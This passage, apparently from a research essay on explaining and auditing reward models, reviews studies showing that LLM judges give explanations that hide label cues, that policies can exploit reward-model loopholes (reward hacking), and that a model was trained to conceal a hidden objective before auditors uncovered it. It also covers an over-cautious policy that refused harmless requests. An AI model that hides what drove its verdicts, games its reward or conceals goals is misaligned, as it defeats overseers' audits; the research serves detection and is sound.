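Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by adding false labels to responses. Six models acted as judges, choosing between two responses and explaining their choice. In one test, the researchers labelled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points towards the supposedly newer response, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates in any of these explanations. Gemma and Qwen models mentioned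 them about half the time on factual questions, but the dates still influenced their choices. Labels about whether a human or an AI had written the response also influenced the judges, and almost no explanation mentioned them. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), likewise found that judges justified their verdicts by the content and didn't mention the label.

These are older models choosing between whole responses, and a judge used in training would not normally see such labels. But a policy could supply similar cues in its own text, for example by mentioning a recent date or an expert source. Someone who audited only the explanations would not find out that the cues had worked.

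Explanations can also change while the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges two summaries with correct labels, swapped labels or no labels, and found that the explanations shifted to fit misleading labels. To reduce this effect, they had the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The judge couldn't edit these notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them alone. This made both verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels. A judge can still quote selectively, but a reader can compare its notes with the source.

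A judge may also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke experts' explanations of their preferences into separate points and measured how many appeared among a judge's top five reasons. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. In one example, users wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the response that kept to the limit and named the product. OpenAI's o3 gave mostly the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response, but because of its emojis and a heading that said the texts were under 100 characters, a claim o3-mini hadn't checked.

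The 40% figure slightly understates the judges' performance, since some experts made up to seven points and a judge limited to five reasons could not match them all. It also measures whether a judge's reasons agree with the experts' reasons, not whether they caused its verdict. When the researchers rewarded a judge for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts, the match in reasons rose from 25% to 37%. The training may have led the judge to base its verdicts on the same things as the experts, or it may only have taught the judge to write similar reasons.

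Some criteria can be checked without knowing the judge's reasons. For example, a reader can tell from the response alone whether it "tells the user to call emergency services now". But two careful readers could disagree about whether a response meets the criterion "treating the user as an intelligent adult", one of the four helpfulness items that Gaebler and colleagues adjusted. If the verdict on that item looks odd, the judge's explanation is weak evidence of what the judge was responding to.

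## How well can an opaque reward model be explained afterwards?

A single-score reward model gives no reasons for its scores, not even the unreliable ones a language-model judge gives. Researchers can try to explain one by changing its inputs and observing the score, looking for patterns in the preference data, inferring what it rewards from the policy it trained, or analyzing the network's internal computations. These methods have found real faults, including some that nobody had predicted, but none gives a complete account of what a reward model rewards.

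### Changing the input and watching the score

Some of the earliest work used simple games. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on pictures of a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners and 0 otherwise. The model received a picture from before each move and one from after. A saliency map, which here showed how strongly each pixel affected the score, revealed that the first picture hardly mattered. This was odd because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the second picture alone doesn't show where the goal was.

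The researchers guessed that the model had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with drawings that the game would never produce. When they erased the goal, the score was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they drew goals in both corners and put the agent on one of them, the score was close to 0. Rudin objects that saliency maps locate the important pixels without showing how a network uses them. That was true here too, but the drawings showed how the model used those pixels.

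The wrong rule still trained good policies, even on a grid with two goals. It would have failed badly in a game with an object that destroys goals, because the agent would have headed straight for that object. Michaud and colleagues therefore use saliency maps to generate hypotheses and altered inputs to test them, and they warn that neither method predicts how a policy will behave.

Nobody can test a reward model on every possible text, but Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models on every possible single-token answer to one prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

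Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. One gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalise these words because they appear mostly in training responses that people rejected as unsafe. A policy trained on such a model might learn to avoid mentioning gay people at all.

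Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models even after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was. They think the preference comes from the original language model, which learned to predict common words.

This search is faithful to the model because it reports the model's own scores, but its coverage is limited. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, and a chatbot's answers often run to hundreds of tokens. Christian and colleagues used an optimiser to look for longer sequences with high or low scores, but this method can't try every possible sequence.

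### Explaining the preference data

A reward model learns from labelled pairs of responses, so patterns in the labels should explain some of what it rewards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for such patterns without deciding beforehand what they might be. They embedded each response, subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had only 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for any pair.

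GPT-5 named each feature after comparing five pairs in which it was strongly active. A smaller model then used the name alone to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if these labels didn't correlate significantly with its activity. Finally, they estimated how much each remaining feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held fixed. Here are some of the results:

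| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| Community Alignment (value-laden questions) | Emphasises sustainable options | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |

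LMArena users often voted for toxic content over a refusal, which should worry anyone who trains a reward model on their votes. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. Gaebler and colleagues list Movva and colleagues' method among those that reveal biases without mitigating them, which seems unfair given this improvement.

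A logistic regression on a handful of named features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model. The regression therefore achieved about two-thirds of the black box's advantage over chance. The other third might consist of subtle judgments of quality or include a serious fault. The features describe the labels rather than any particular reward model, and two models that fit the same labels can disagree about unusual responses. The researchers add that their features only correlate with people's choices. This matters less than it would in medicine, because a reward model can learn a correlation as easily as a cause.

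*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises preferences as a short list of principles. A language model generates rules that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and counts how often each agrees with the recorded choices. It then discards rules that don't help or rarely apply. If the list is a good summary, a judge that follows it should make the same choices as the original labellers.

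Ordinary preferences make this a weak test, because a judge given no principles already agrees with most of them. The researchers therefore reversed every label in one dataset. A judge that followed principles recovered from 324 pairs matched 61% of new reversed labels, compared with 34% for a judge using its own standards. However, reversing the second judge's verdicts would have matched about 66%, slightly more than following the principles did.

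On small artificial datasets, the method often recovered something close to the true rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of principles lose information and that a different list could explain the same choices, which is the Rashomon effect applied to principles instead of models. A developer therefore can't conclude from a sensible list that the labellers, or a reward model trained on their choices, followed those principles.

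### Working backwards from the policy

An outside auditor may have access to a policy but not to the reward model that trained it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward from the difference between the policy before and after training. If training had found the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β, then for any response to a given prompt

reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training) + constant

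Suppose training made response A four times as likely and response B half as likely. A's reward must then exceed B's by β × log(4/0.5), or about 2.1β. The researchers train a new network rather than calculate these ratios directly. The network learns to pick the trained policy's response out of a set that also contains four responses from the original policy, and its score for each response serves as the reconstructed reward.

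They tested this on policies trained with five known reward models, including ArmoRM. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means both rank all responses in the same order. The two rewards also shared about 90% of the responses in their top tenths, where reward hacking would appear. When the researchers trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original policies 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart.

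Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were unusually active in examples of known reward hacking. For a policy that had become too cautious, they found 19 such features, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Further training that penalised these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

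This is a good way to repair a known fault, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it is much less useful for unexpected ones. The reconstruction isn't unique either, because many different rewards can produce the same policy, as in the grid game. If a reward model contains a loophole that the policy hasn't discovered yet, the policy's behaviour won't reveal it. This matters for safety because the policy might find the loophole after another thousand training updates.

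### An exact sum that misleads about causes

Nadaf's reward-lens library examines the calculation inside the reward model itself. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes the information at each word. Each part adds its own list of numbers to a running total, and the score is a weighted sum of the final total. For a network with 32 layers, the score therefore splits exactly into

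r = b + e + (a1 + m1) + (a2 + m2) + … + (a32 + m32)

where b is a constant, e is the contribution of the initial word representations, and each a and m is the contribution of one layer's attention or MLP part. (ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, so the library uses the average of its 19 objectives as a stand-in for its score.)

The terms always add up to the score, but that doesn't show that the largest ones determine it. For each quality Nadaf tested, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in both Skywork and ArmoRM. To measure a part's effect, Nadaf ran the better answer through the network, replaced that part's output with its output for the worse answer, and recorded the change in the score.

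An invented network with three parts shows how the two measurements can differ:

| Part | Contribution, better answer | Contribution, worse answer | Change in score when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detects advice to call an ambulance | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B: adds 3 if A has detected the advice | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| C: adds 5 to every answer | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The reward model gives the better answer a score of 8 and the worse one a 5. Component C contributes the most to these scores, and component A contributes nothing directly. But C adds the same amount to every answer, so it doesn't explain the 3-point difference. Swapping A eliminates the better answer's lead because it removes the signal that component B depends on.

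In the real networks, contributions were no guide to effects. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of the two across all 64 parts:

| Quality tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The evidence is thin because each of the six correlations comes from a single preference pair. Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model for other measurements, but a full set of swaps takes half an hour per pair. Running the swaps on all the pairs would have taken one GPU about two weeks per model.

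The swaps also have problems. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, swapping the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, although the better and worse answers in such pairs differ by only 6.4 points on average. Mixing two answers probably put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Nadaf attributes the tiny effects of the late layers to redundancy, meaning that other parts make up for the one that changed. Redundancy can't fully explain the last MLP's tiny effect, because no later part could react to the change. The last MLP may add about the same amount to both answers, as C does. Or the swap may have missed the final word, where the network produces its score, because the two answers had different lengths.

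Despite these doubts, the invented network shows that an exact sum can mislead about causes. Rubrics avoid this problem if the judge scores each criterion separately. The verdicts then don't affect each other, so changing one changes the total by exactly that criterion's weight.

Nadaf's test that adds a concept's direction to the network's internal state is also easy to misread. Pushing towards "confidence" raised Skywork's score by 0.77 points per unit, and pushing towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71, although the two are nearly opposites. The directions probably share something else, perhaps general answer quality. A developer who had tested only confidence would have concluded that the model rewards confident wording.

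### Removing a bias without a full explanation

The best case for post-hoc work is that developers can sometimes fix a fault without knowing how the network produces it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, for biases that someone had already reported or might suspect. For each simple bias, they took the average internal state for responses with some feature, such as an expression of doubt, and subtracted the average for similar responses without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then edited the internal state h of every new response:

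h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the state extends in the direction p. When α is 1, the edit removes that component completely. If p·h is 3 and each unit in that direction adds 0.4 points to the score, removing the component lowers the score by 1.2 points.

| Bias | What the tests found | Result of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them even when correct | Much smaller bias |
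| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average if the correct answer began by expressing doubt | Smaller bias in all five models |
| Position | Scores depended on where the correct option stood in a list | Smaller bias in three models |
| Sycophancy | Models often favoured a user's wrong answer | No improvement without a cost elsewhere |
| Writing style | Scores correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models | Classed as resistant to such edits |

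The length result shows that fixing one bias in a reward model can introduce another. Developers had trained the newer models on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, but this biased the models toward short answers, so they scored some wrong answers above correct but wordy ones.

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy using only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The edit could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. The direction for agreeing with the user apparently overlaps with signals that the model needs. In tests with Nadaf's library, Skywork and ArmoRM had strongly penalised sycophancy, but those tests used only two pairs, which is far too few to rule out a bias. The results don't strictly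 conflict, because Fein and colleagues tested newer Skywork models.

Combining all three edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The edits also worked beyond the data used to build them. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the length edit nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not train policies with reinforcement learning on the edited models, so they don't know whether a policy would learn to get around the edit.

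An edit can also do damage if it is too strong. The researchers attached low, medium or high confidence ratings to answers and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for high confidence and its ability to identify the right answer. For one Skywork model, the full edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but increasing α to 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. For another, the full edit cut it from 0.35 to 0.13. Developers therefore have to measure the edit's effect on each model, which they can do without understanding anything else about the network.

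### Searching for a hidden objective

Fein and colleagues knew which biases to test for, but researchers in a 2025 Anthropic exercise had to discover a language model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that the model had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained to hide them. It believed, for example, that reward models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. The model was a policy, not a reward model, but the exercise resembles a search for unknown faults in a reward model.

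*Diff Mining* applies a newer method to the same model, looking for words that fine-tuning made more likely. The results include "chocolate" and "Kotlin", as well as "AI", which hints at the common theme. The method is a promising source of leads, but "chocolate" is easy to recognise as a success when the list of 52 beliefs is at hand. An auditor without that list would have to work out what the word meant and would not know how many beliefs were still missing.

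The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Both teams mostly study policies, but a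 reward model is usually the same kind of network with a different last layer, so explaining one completely is unlikely to be much easier.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

An explanation method can help find faults even if most of its suggestions are wrong. Suppose it suggests 40 possible faults and only five are real. A developer can write test responses for each suggestion, score them with the reward model, and discard the 35 false alarms. The reward model's own scores are then the evidence for the other five, so nobody has to trust the explanation. Rudin's argument that people can't trust an explanation with 90% fidelity hardly applies when explanations are used this way.

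Certifying that a reward model has no serious fault is much harder than finding one, because the claim covers every response that a policy might produce. Features that recover two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over chance are enough to show that voters dislike refusals, but they leave the remaining third unexplained. Combining methods helps less if they miss the same faults, which is likely. Three methods that each found 70% of faults would together miss only 2.7% if their misses were independent, but all three may miss faults that are too rare to show up in the data and too strange for anyone to test. Optimising a policy against the reward model can still find such faults.

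Other uses need an intermediate standard. A developer who edits out a bias needs good measurements of the bias and any side effects, but not a full account of the network. Someone investigating why a dangerous answer scored highly needs to know what caused that score, and a list of contributions may point to the wrong part of the network even if the contributions sum exactly to the score.

An interpretable design makes certification easier only for the parts that people can read. An engineer can check every rule in a reward tree, but only the criteria and weights in a rubric-based system. To examine the judge model that applies the rubric, developers still have only the incomplete methods used to explain opaque reward models.

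## Does an interpretable reward model cost accuracy?

Developers would have little reason to use an opaque reward model if an interpretable one scored responses just as well. Rudin's claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. Even for tables, the evidence is mixed, and text adds a further problem.

### Results on tables

On the lending, pneumonia and recidivism data, black boxes and carefully built readable models had nearly equal accuracy in most cases. Results from broader benchmarks are similar. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, focused on additive models, the family that includes the pneumonia model. Billa and colleagues describe their results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

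Billa and colleagues' own benchmark covers 16 readable methods and 216 datasets. It includes no black-box models, so it shows only how much the choice of readable method matters. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, additive models with pairwise interactions ranked first and plain linear models ranked in the bottom group. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, most methods were hard to tell apart. A study whose only readable model is linear can therefore overstate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model, especially when the task is to predict a number.

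Billa and colleagues also held back a quarter of the range of outcomes and tested the models on it. For example, a model might have to predict the highest values after training only on lower ones. The additive models still ranked near the top, while decision trees fell in the ranking. Reward models face a similar test, because training pushes a policy towards responses that score higher than most of the responses people compared.

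Simple models fall far behind more complex ones on some datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested models on seven datasets, and the table shows four. The scores are macro F1, which averages how reliably a model identifies each class, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
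| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |

The last column is their own design. A neural network processes the table, a sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal state into features, and a weighted sum of the features gives the prediction. It nearly matches XGBoost on gestures. But a prediction about forest cover uses 115 active features on average, and the names of the features come from rules that the researchers fitted afterwards. On a dataset about incomes, the rules they list cover between 24% and 82% of the examples that strongly activate the feature. The design recovers most of the accuracy, but a reader gets a long sum of partly explained terms. (The comparison also leaves out additive models, which might have done better than logistic regression.)

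Simple models are often less accurate because features interact. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several methods of predicting bicycle rentals. Eight in the morning is presumably busy on workdays and quiet on Sundays, and a model that adds one curve for the hour to another for the type of day can't represent that. An additive model with only single-feature curves had a typical error of 99.8 rentals. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced this to 49.4, and XGBoost reached 40.6.

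Koike also argues that the graphs in standard additive models are often too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only 15 terms, each shaped like a single hill or valley over two features. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, so most of the lost accuracy came from making the graphs easy to read. On California house prices, an additive model that included pairs of features did as well as XGBoost, but the simpler graphs again increased the error. Whether readability reduces accuracy therefore depends partly on how much we expect people to read the graphs.

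### What pretrained networks changed

For years, boosted trees were the strongest black-box models for tabular data. That changed with TabPFN, a network that Hollmann and colleagues pretrained on artificial tables, and TabICLv2 is now a strong rival. Both models read a table's labelled rows as context and predict new rows without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared them with older methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

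| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TabPFNv2 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Additive model with pairs | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The additive model was never more than two points behind CatBoost, but it was between 1.4 and 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of pretrained networks like TabICLv2, since the researchers limited every training set to 1,600 rows and pretraining helps most when data are scarce. Still, the claim that interpretable models match the best black boxes on tabular data was more accurate before these networks appeared.

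Eisenberg and colleagues recovered much of the difference with a hybrid. They fit one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the network's internal representations to find up to 400 similar rows and fit a linear correction to those. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models, and on average it trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 points. A reader can see exactly how much each column added to the score but not why the network chose those rows, and the formula changes from case to case. A partly interpretable reward model is similar, in that its last step is readable but depends on an opaque network.

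### Why text is different

A table of credit records already contains the useful features, but a written answer is a sequence of words, and simple formulas over words leave out a lot of the meaning. For example, any formula that adds up points for words gives the same score to "The drug is safe but the dose is not" and "The dose is safe but the drug is not", because both contain the same words. An accurate reward model has to compute features that depend on word order, context and knowledge of the world.

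Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that many algorithms perform about equally well on most tabular datasets, but that some methods, such as transformers (the networks behind current language models), are clearly best for text.

For text, nobody expects a table that assigns points to words to match the accuracy of a large network. It is still unclear how much accuracy a reward model loses when a network produces named scores and the reward is computed only from those scores. Movva and colleagues' regression on a handful of named features achieved only about two-thirds of a black box's advantage over chance. That estimate is pessimistic, because they were looking for a short description of the data, and developers can give a reward model many more features.

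### Scores on RewardBench 2

The most common benchmark for reward models is RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as 1,865 cases in six groups. In five of the groups, each case has one good response and three worse ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth group, Ties, tests whether a model gives similar scores to several equally correct answers. The overall score is the average of the six group scores.

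Zhang and colleagues used it to test SARM, their reward model that adds up learned features. Here are the results that bear on the cost of readability:

| Reward model | Billions of parameters | Overall | Safety group | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 | 91.3 | Skywork's 80,000 pairs |
| Skywork-8B (opaque) | 7.5 | 71.8 | 94.2 | Skywork's 80,000 pairs |
| SARM-4B with a random encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 | 88.9 | Skywork's 80,000 pairs |
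| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 | 82.2 | About a million other pairs, plus ratings |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 | 87.3 | Skywork's 80,000 pairs |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 | 62.5 | 84.9 | Skywork's 80,000 pairs |

SARM-4B and Skywork-8B offer the closest thing to a fair comparison here because they share preference data and both started from 8-billion-parameter Llama models. SARM-4B scored higher with about half the network. But Zhang and colleagues took Skywork's score from a public leaderboard rather than retraining the model, so the two may differ in how carefully their developers tuned them. SARM-4B also had the advantage of a pretrained autoencoder.

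I would treat this pair as tied. The lead is only 1.8 points, and with 1,865 cases, chance alone can move each model's score by about a point. Nearly three-quarters of the lead comes from the Ties group, and without that group the scores are 72.4 and 71.7. Skywork was ahead by 2.9 points on safety, the group that matters most for a safety-critical reward model, though that could also be chance.

The version with the random encoder is the same size as SARM-4B and uses the same preference data, so the 5.2-point gap between them probably measures the value of pretrained features, not the accuracy lost by making the model interpretable. To measure that loss, Zhang and colleagues would have needed an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained in the same way, but without an autoencoder. Their table also has no opaque model as small as SARM-2B or SARM-3B, so those scores mainly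 show that a smaller base model gives a worse reward model.

ArmoRM's score is harder to interpret because its developers used different data and a different training procedure. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores from RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can judge a response's content regardless of its style. ArmoRM scored 69.2 on RM-Bench and Skywork-8B scored 64.7, the reverse of their order on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM's correction for length may have helped it on RM-Bench.

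These results date from 2025, and opaque models have improved a lot since. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports that a newer Skywork model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, 12 points more than the old one. Like the old model, it is built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so a larger network doesn't explain the gain. More and better preference data probably explain most of it. A variant trained with a set of 40 million pairs scored 96.0 on RM-Bench, where the old model scored 64.7.

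The small differences between SARM-4B and the old Skywork model hardly matter next to gains like these. It matters more whether readable designs would gain as much from 500 times as much data. SARM's 65,536 features leave plenty of room for improvement, but a model limited to ten concepts might stop improving much earlier, because training on more pairs can't make it use a quality that isn't on its list.

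Rubric systems are more accurate than their simplicity might suggest. Auto-Rubric, which uses a judge with 32 billion parameters, scored 82.3 on RewardBench 2. On a third benchmark, JudgeBench, it slightly outscored the newer Skywork model, 80.9 to 80.0, but its judge is four times as large as that model. A rubric system built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored only 67.3 on RewardBench 2, even with five votes per decision. The two rubric systems differ in training data too, so the judge's size can't explain the whole 15-point gap. But the weaker judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also made far more errors. A developer who switches to a rubric with a weak judge could easily blame the rubric for errors caused by the judge.

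### Accurate rewards and good policies

Laguna and colleagues built a concept bottleneck that learned better concept scores without getting worse at predicting preferences. This doesn't show that a bottleneck preserves accuracy, because they compared it only with other versions of itself. They also calculated the preference labels from the same ten concepts the bottleneck uses, so the labels contained no other information for it to leave out.

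Their results also depend on the network that processes the text. The main experiment used Llama 2, which was released before the dataset of responses. When they switched to Llama 3, whose pretraining data probably included that dataset, adding more concept labels brought little or no improvement. A comparison between readable and opaque reward models could be distorted in the same way if the base model's pretraining data included the test data.

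Reward trees have had a better test. Bewley and colleagues trained both trees and neural networks on up to 1,000 comparisons of simulated flights, then measured how well the resulting policies flew. They knew the true reward, so they could calculate

regret ratio = (Jtrue − Jlearned) / (Jtrue − Jrandom)

where each J is the median true reward that a policy earns. Jtrue is for policies that use the true reward directly, Jlearned is for policies that use a learned reward model, and Jrandom is for random flying. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward was as useful as the true one, and 1 means that it was useless. The table gives the median of ten runs.

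| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow (join another jet in formation) | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase (keep up with a jet that turns at random) | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land (approach a runway) | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Here readability reduced performance modestly on every task. (The negative ratio means that those policies did slightly better than policies using the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.) The loss was largest on Follow, which has the simplest true reward, a linear function. A tree approximates a linear function in flat steps, so a policy gains no reward for flying slightly better until it reaches the next step. That may explain the result, but three tasks are too few to be sure.

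On Follow and Land, the trees matched the recorded preferences better than the neural networks did but produced worse policies. This may be partly because the algorithm grew the trees to fit those same comparisons, so the match was not tested on new ones. Still, the result is a clear reason not to judge a reward model only by how well it predicts preferences. If Bewley and colleagues had measured only that, they would have concluded that trees were the better choice on two of the three tasks.

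They also deliberately degraded the data. Both kinds of model performed well until about 20% of the comparisons were wrong, and the trees' disadvantage tended to shrink as the data became scarcer or less reliable. This fits Rudin's view that noise favours simple models.

### Does the Rashomon argument carry over?

According to the Rashomon argument, noisy outcomes leave many models about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. Preference labels are certainly noisy. But noise also hides real differences between models. Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, and a reward model picks the truly better response with probability a. Its measured accuracy is then

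a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 77%. If the Rashomon set includes every model within three points of the best score, both belong to it, even though their true accuracy differs by five points. A near-tie on noisy pairs is therefore weak evidence that a simple model is as good as a complex one.

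Overfitting is worst on small datasets, so a developer with 40 million preference pairs has much less reason to simplify the model. The newer Skywork scores suggest that large networks can use that much data.

Rudin and colleagues say that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy generally returns when a simple model has to imitate a fixed, complicated one, because the target is then a complicated function without noise. A reward model trained on preference labels from a single language model is nearly in that position. The argument that a simple model can be just as accurate works better for labels from many people, whose disagreements are real noise.

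So the argument gives little reason to expect that an accurate reward model exists in a simple form. Its other claim, that equally accurate models can work very differently, applies much better to reward models. On the FICO lending data, where logistic regression and Duke's two-layer model were almost equally accurate, Rudin and colleagues scrambled the column that records how much of their available credit borrowers were using. This raised the logistic regression's error by 23% and left the error of Duke's model unchanged. Anyone who could manipulate that column would probably gain a lot under the logistic regression and almost nothing under Duke's model.

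A policy in training is in the same position as that manipulator. Under standard learning theory, the choice among equally complex, equally accurate models shouldn't matter, but the theory assumes that new data resemble the old. Training a policy deliberately breaks this assumption, so two reward models' test scores don't show which is safer on responses that no person has ever compared.

This supports readable models only where people can choose between them by reading them. Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that list every good model of certain simple kinds. One of these algorithms produced the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, and an analyst can search such a list for a tree that obeys some rule. A developer could do the same with formulas over a few named scores and reject every formula that rewards sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues did something close to this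 when they forbade weights with the wrong sign, and they got similar results. No such list exists for the networks that produce the named scores, so developers still can't choose among those networks by reading them.

### Designing a fair test

None of these language-model comparisons isolates the effect of readability on accuracy. A test that did would train two reward models, one readable and one not, from the same base model, with the same preference pairs, computing budget and number of tuning attempts. If the readable design discards half of the network, the test would also need a third model that discards the same half but isn't readable, to separate the effect of the named features from the effect of a shorter network.

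A fair comparison also has to account for labels. A concept bottleneck trained on 10,000 pairs, with ten concept labels for each pair, uses 110,000 labels including the preferences. An opaque model could train on 110,000 pairs with the same number of labels. Researchers could give the opaque model either the extra pairs or the same concept labels as additional training, and ideally they would try both. Rubrics require more evaluations during policy training. If a judge checks 20 criteria separately for each of 8,192 responses, every policy update needs 163,840 verdicts, while a single-score model needs 8,192 scores.

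Several people should label each held-out pair, to reduce noise. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, it takes about 4,000 pairs to distinguish a real one-point difference in accuracy from chance, more than twice the size of RewardBench 2. The test should include answers that are pleasant but false, and report safety separately, since an average over six groups can hide a loss in safety.

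Then comes the more important half, training policies. Both should start from the same model and use the same prompts and optimiser. The KL penalty needs some thought, because if one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as the other's, the same penalty restrains its policy only half as much. The researchers should therefore put the scores on a common scale, or compare policies that have drifted equally far from the starting model. People or outside measures that neither reward model used should judge the results. A version of Bewley and colleagues' ratio would then express the cost:

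cost of readability = (Qopaque − Qreadable) / (Qopaque − Qstart)

Each Q is a measure of quality, such as the share of answers that doctors judge correct and safe. If the starting model gets 40%, the policy trained on the opaque reward gets 60%, and the one trained on the readable reward gets 58%, the readable reward loses a tenth of the improvement that the opaque reward gave. A negative number would mean the readable reward produced the better policy.

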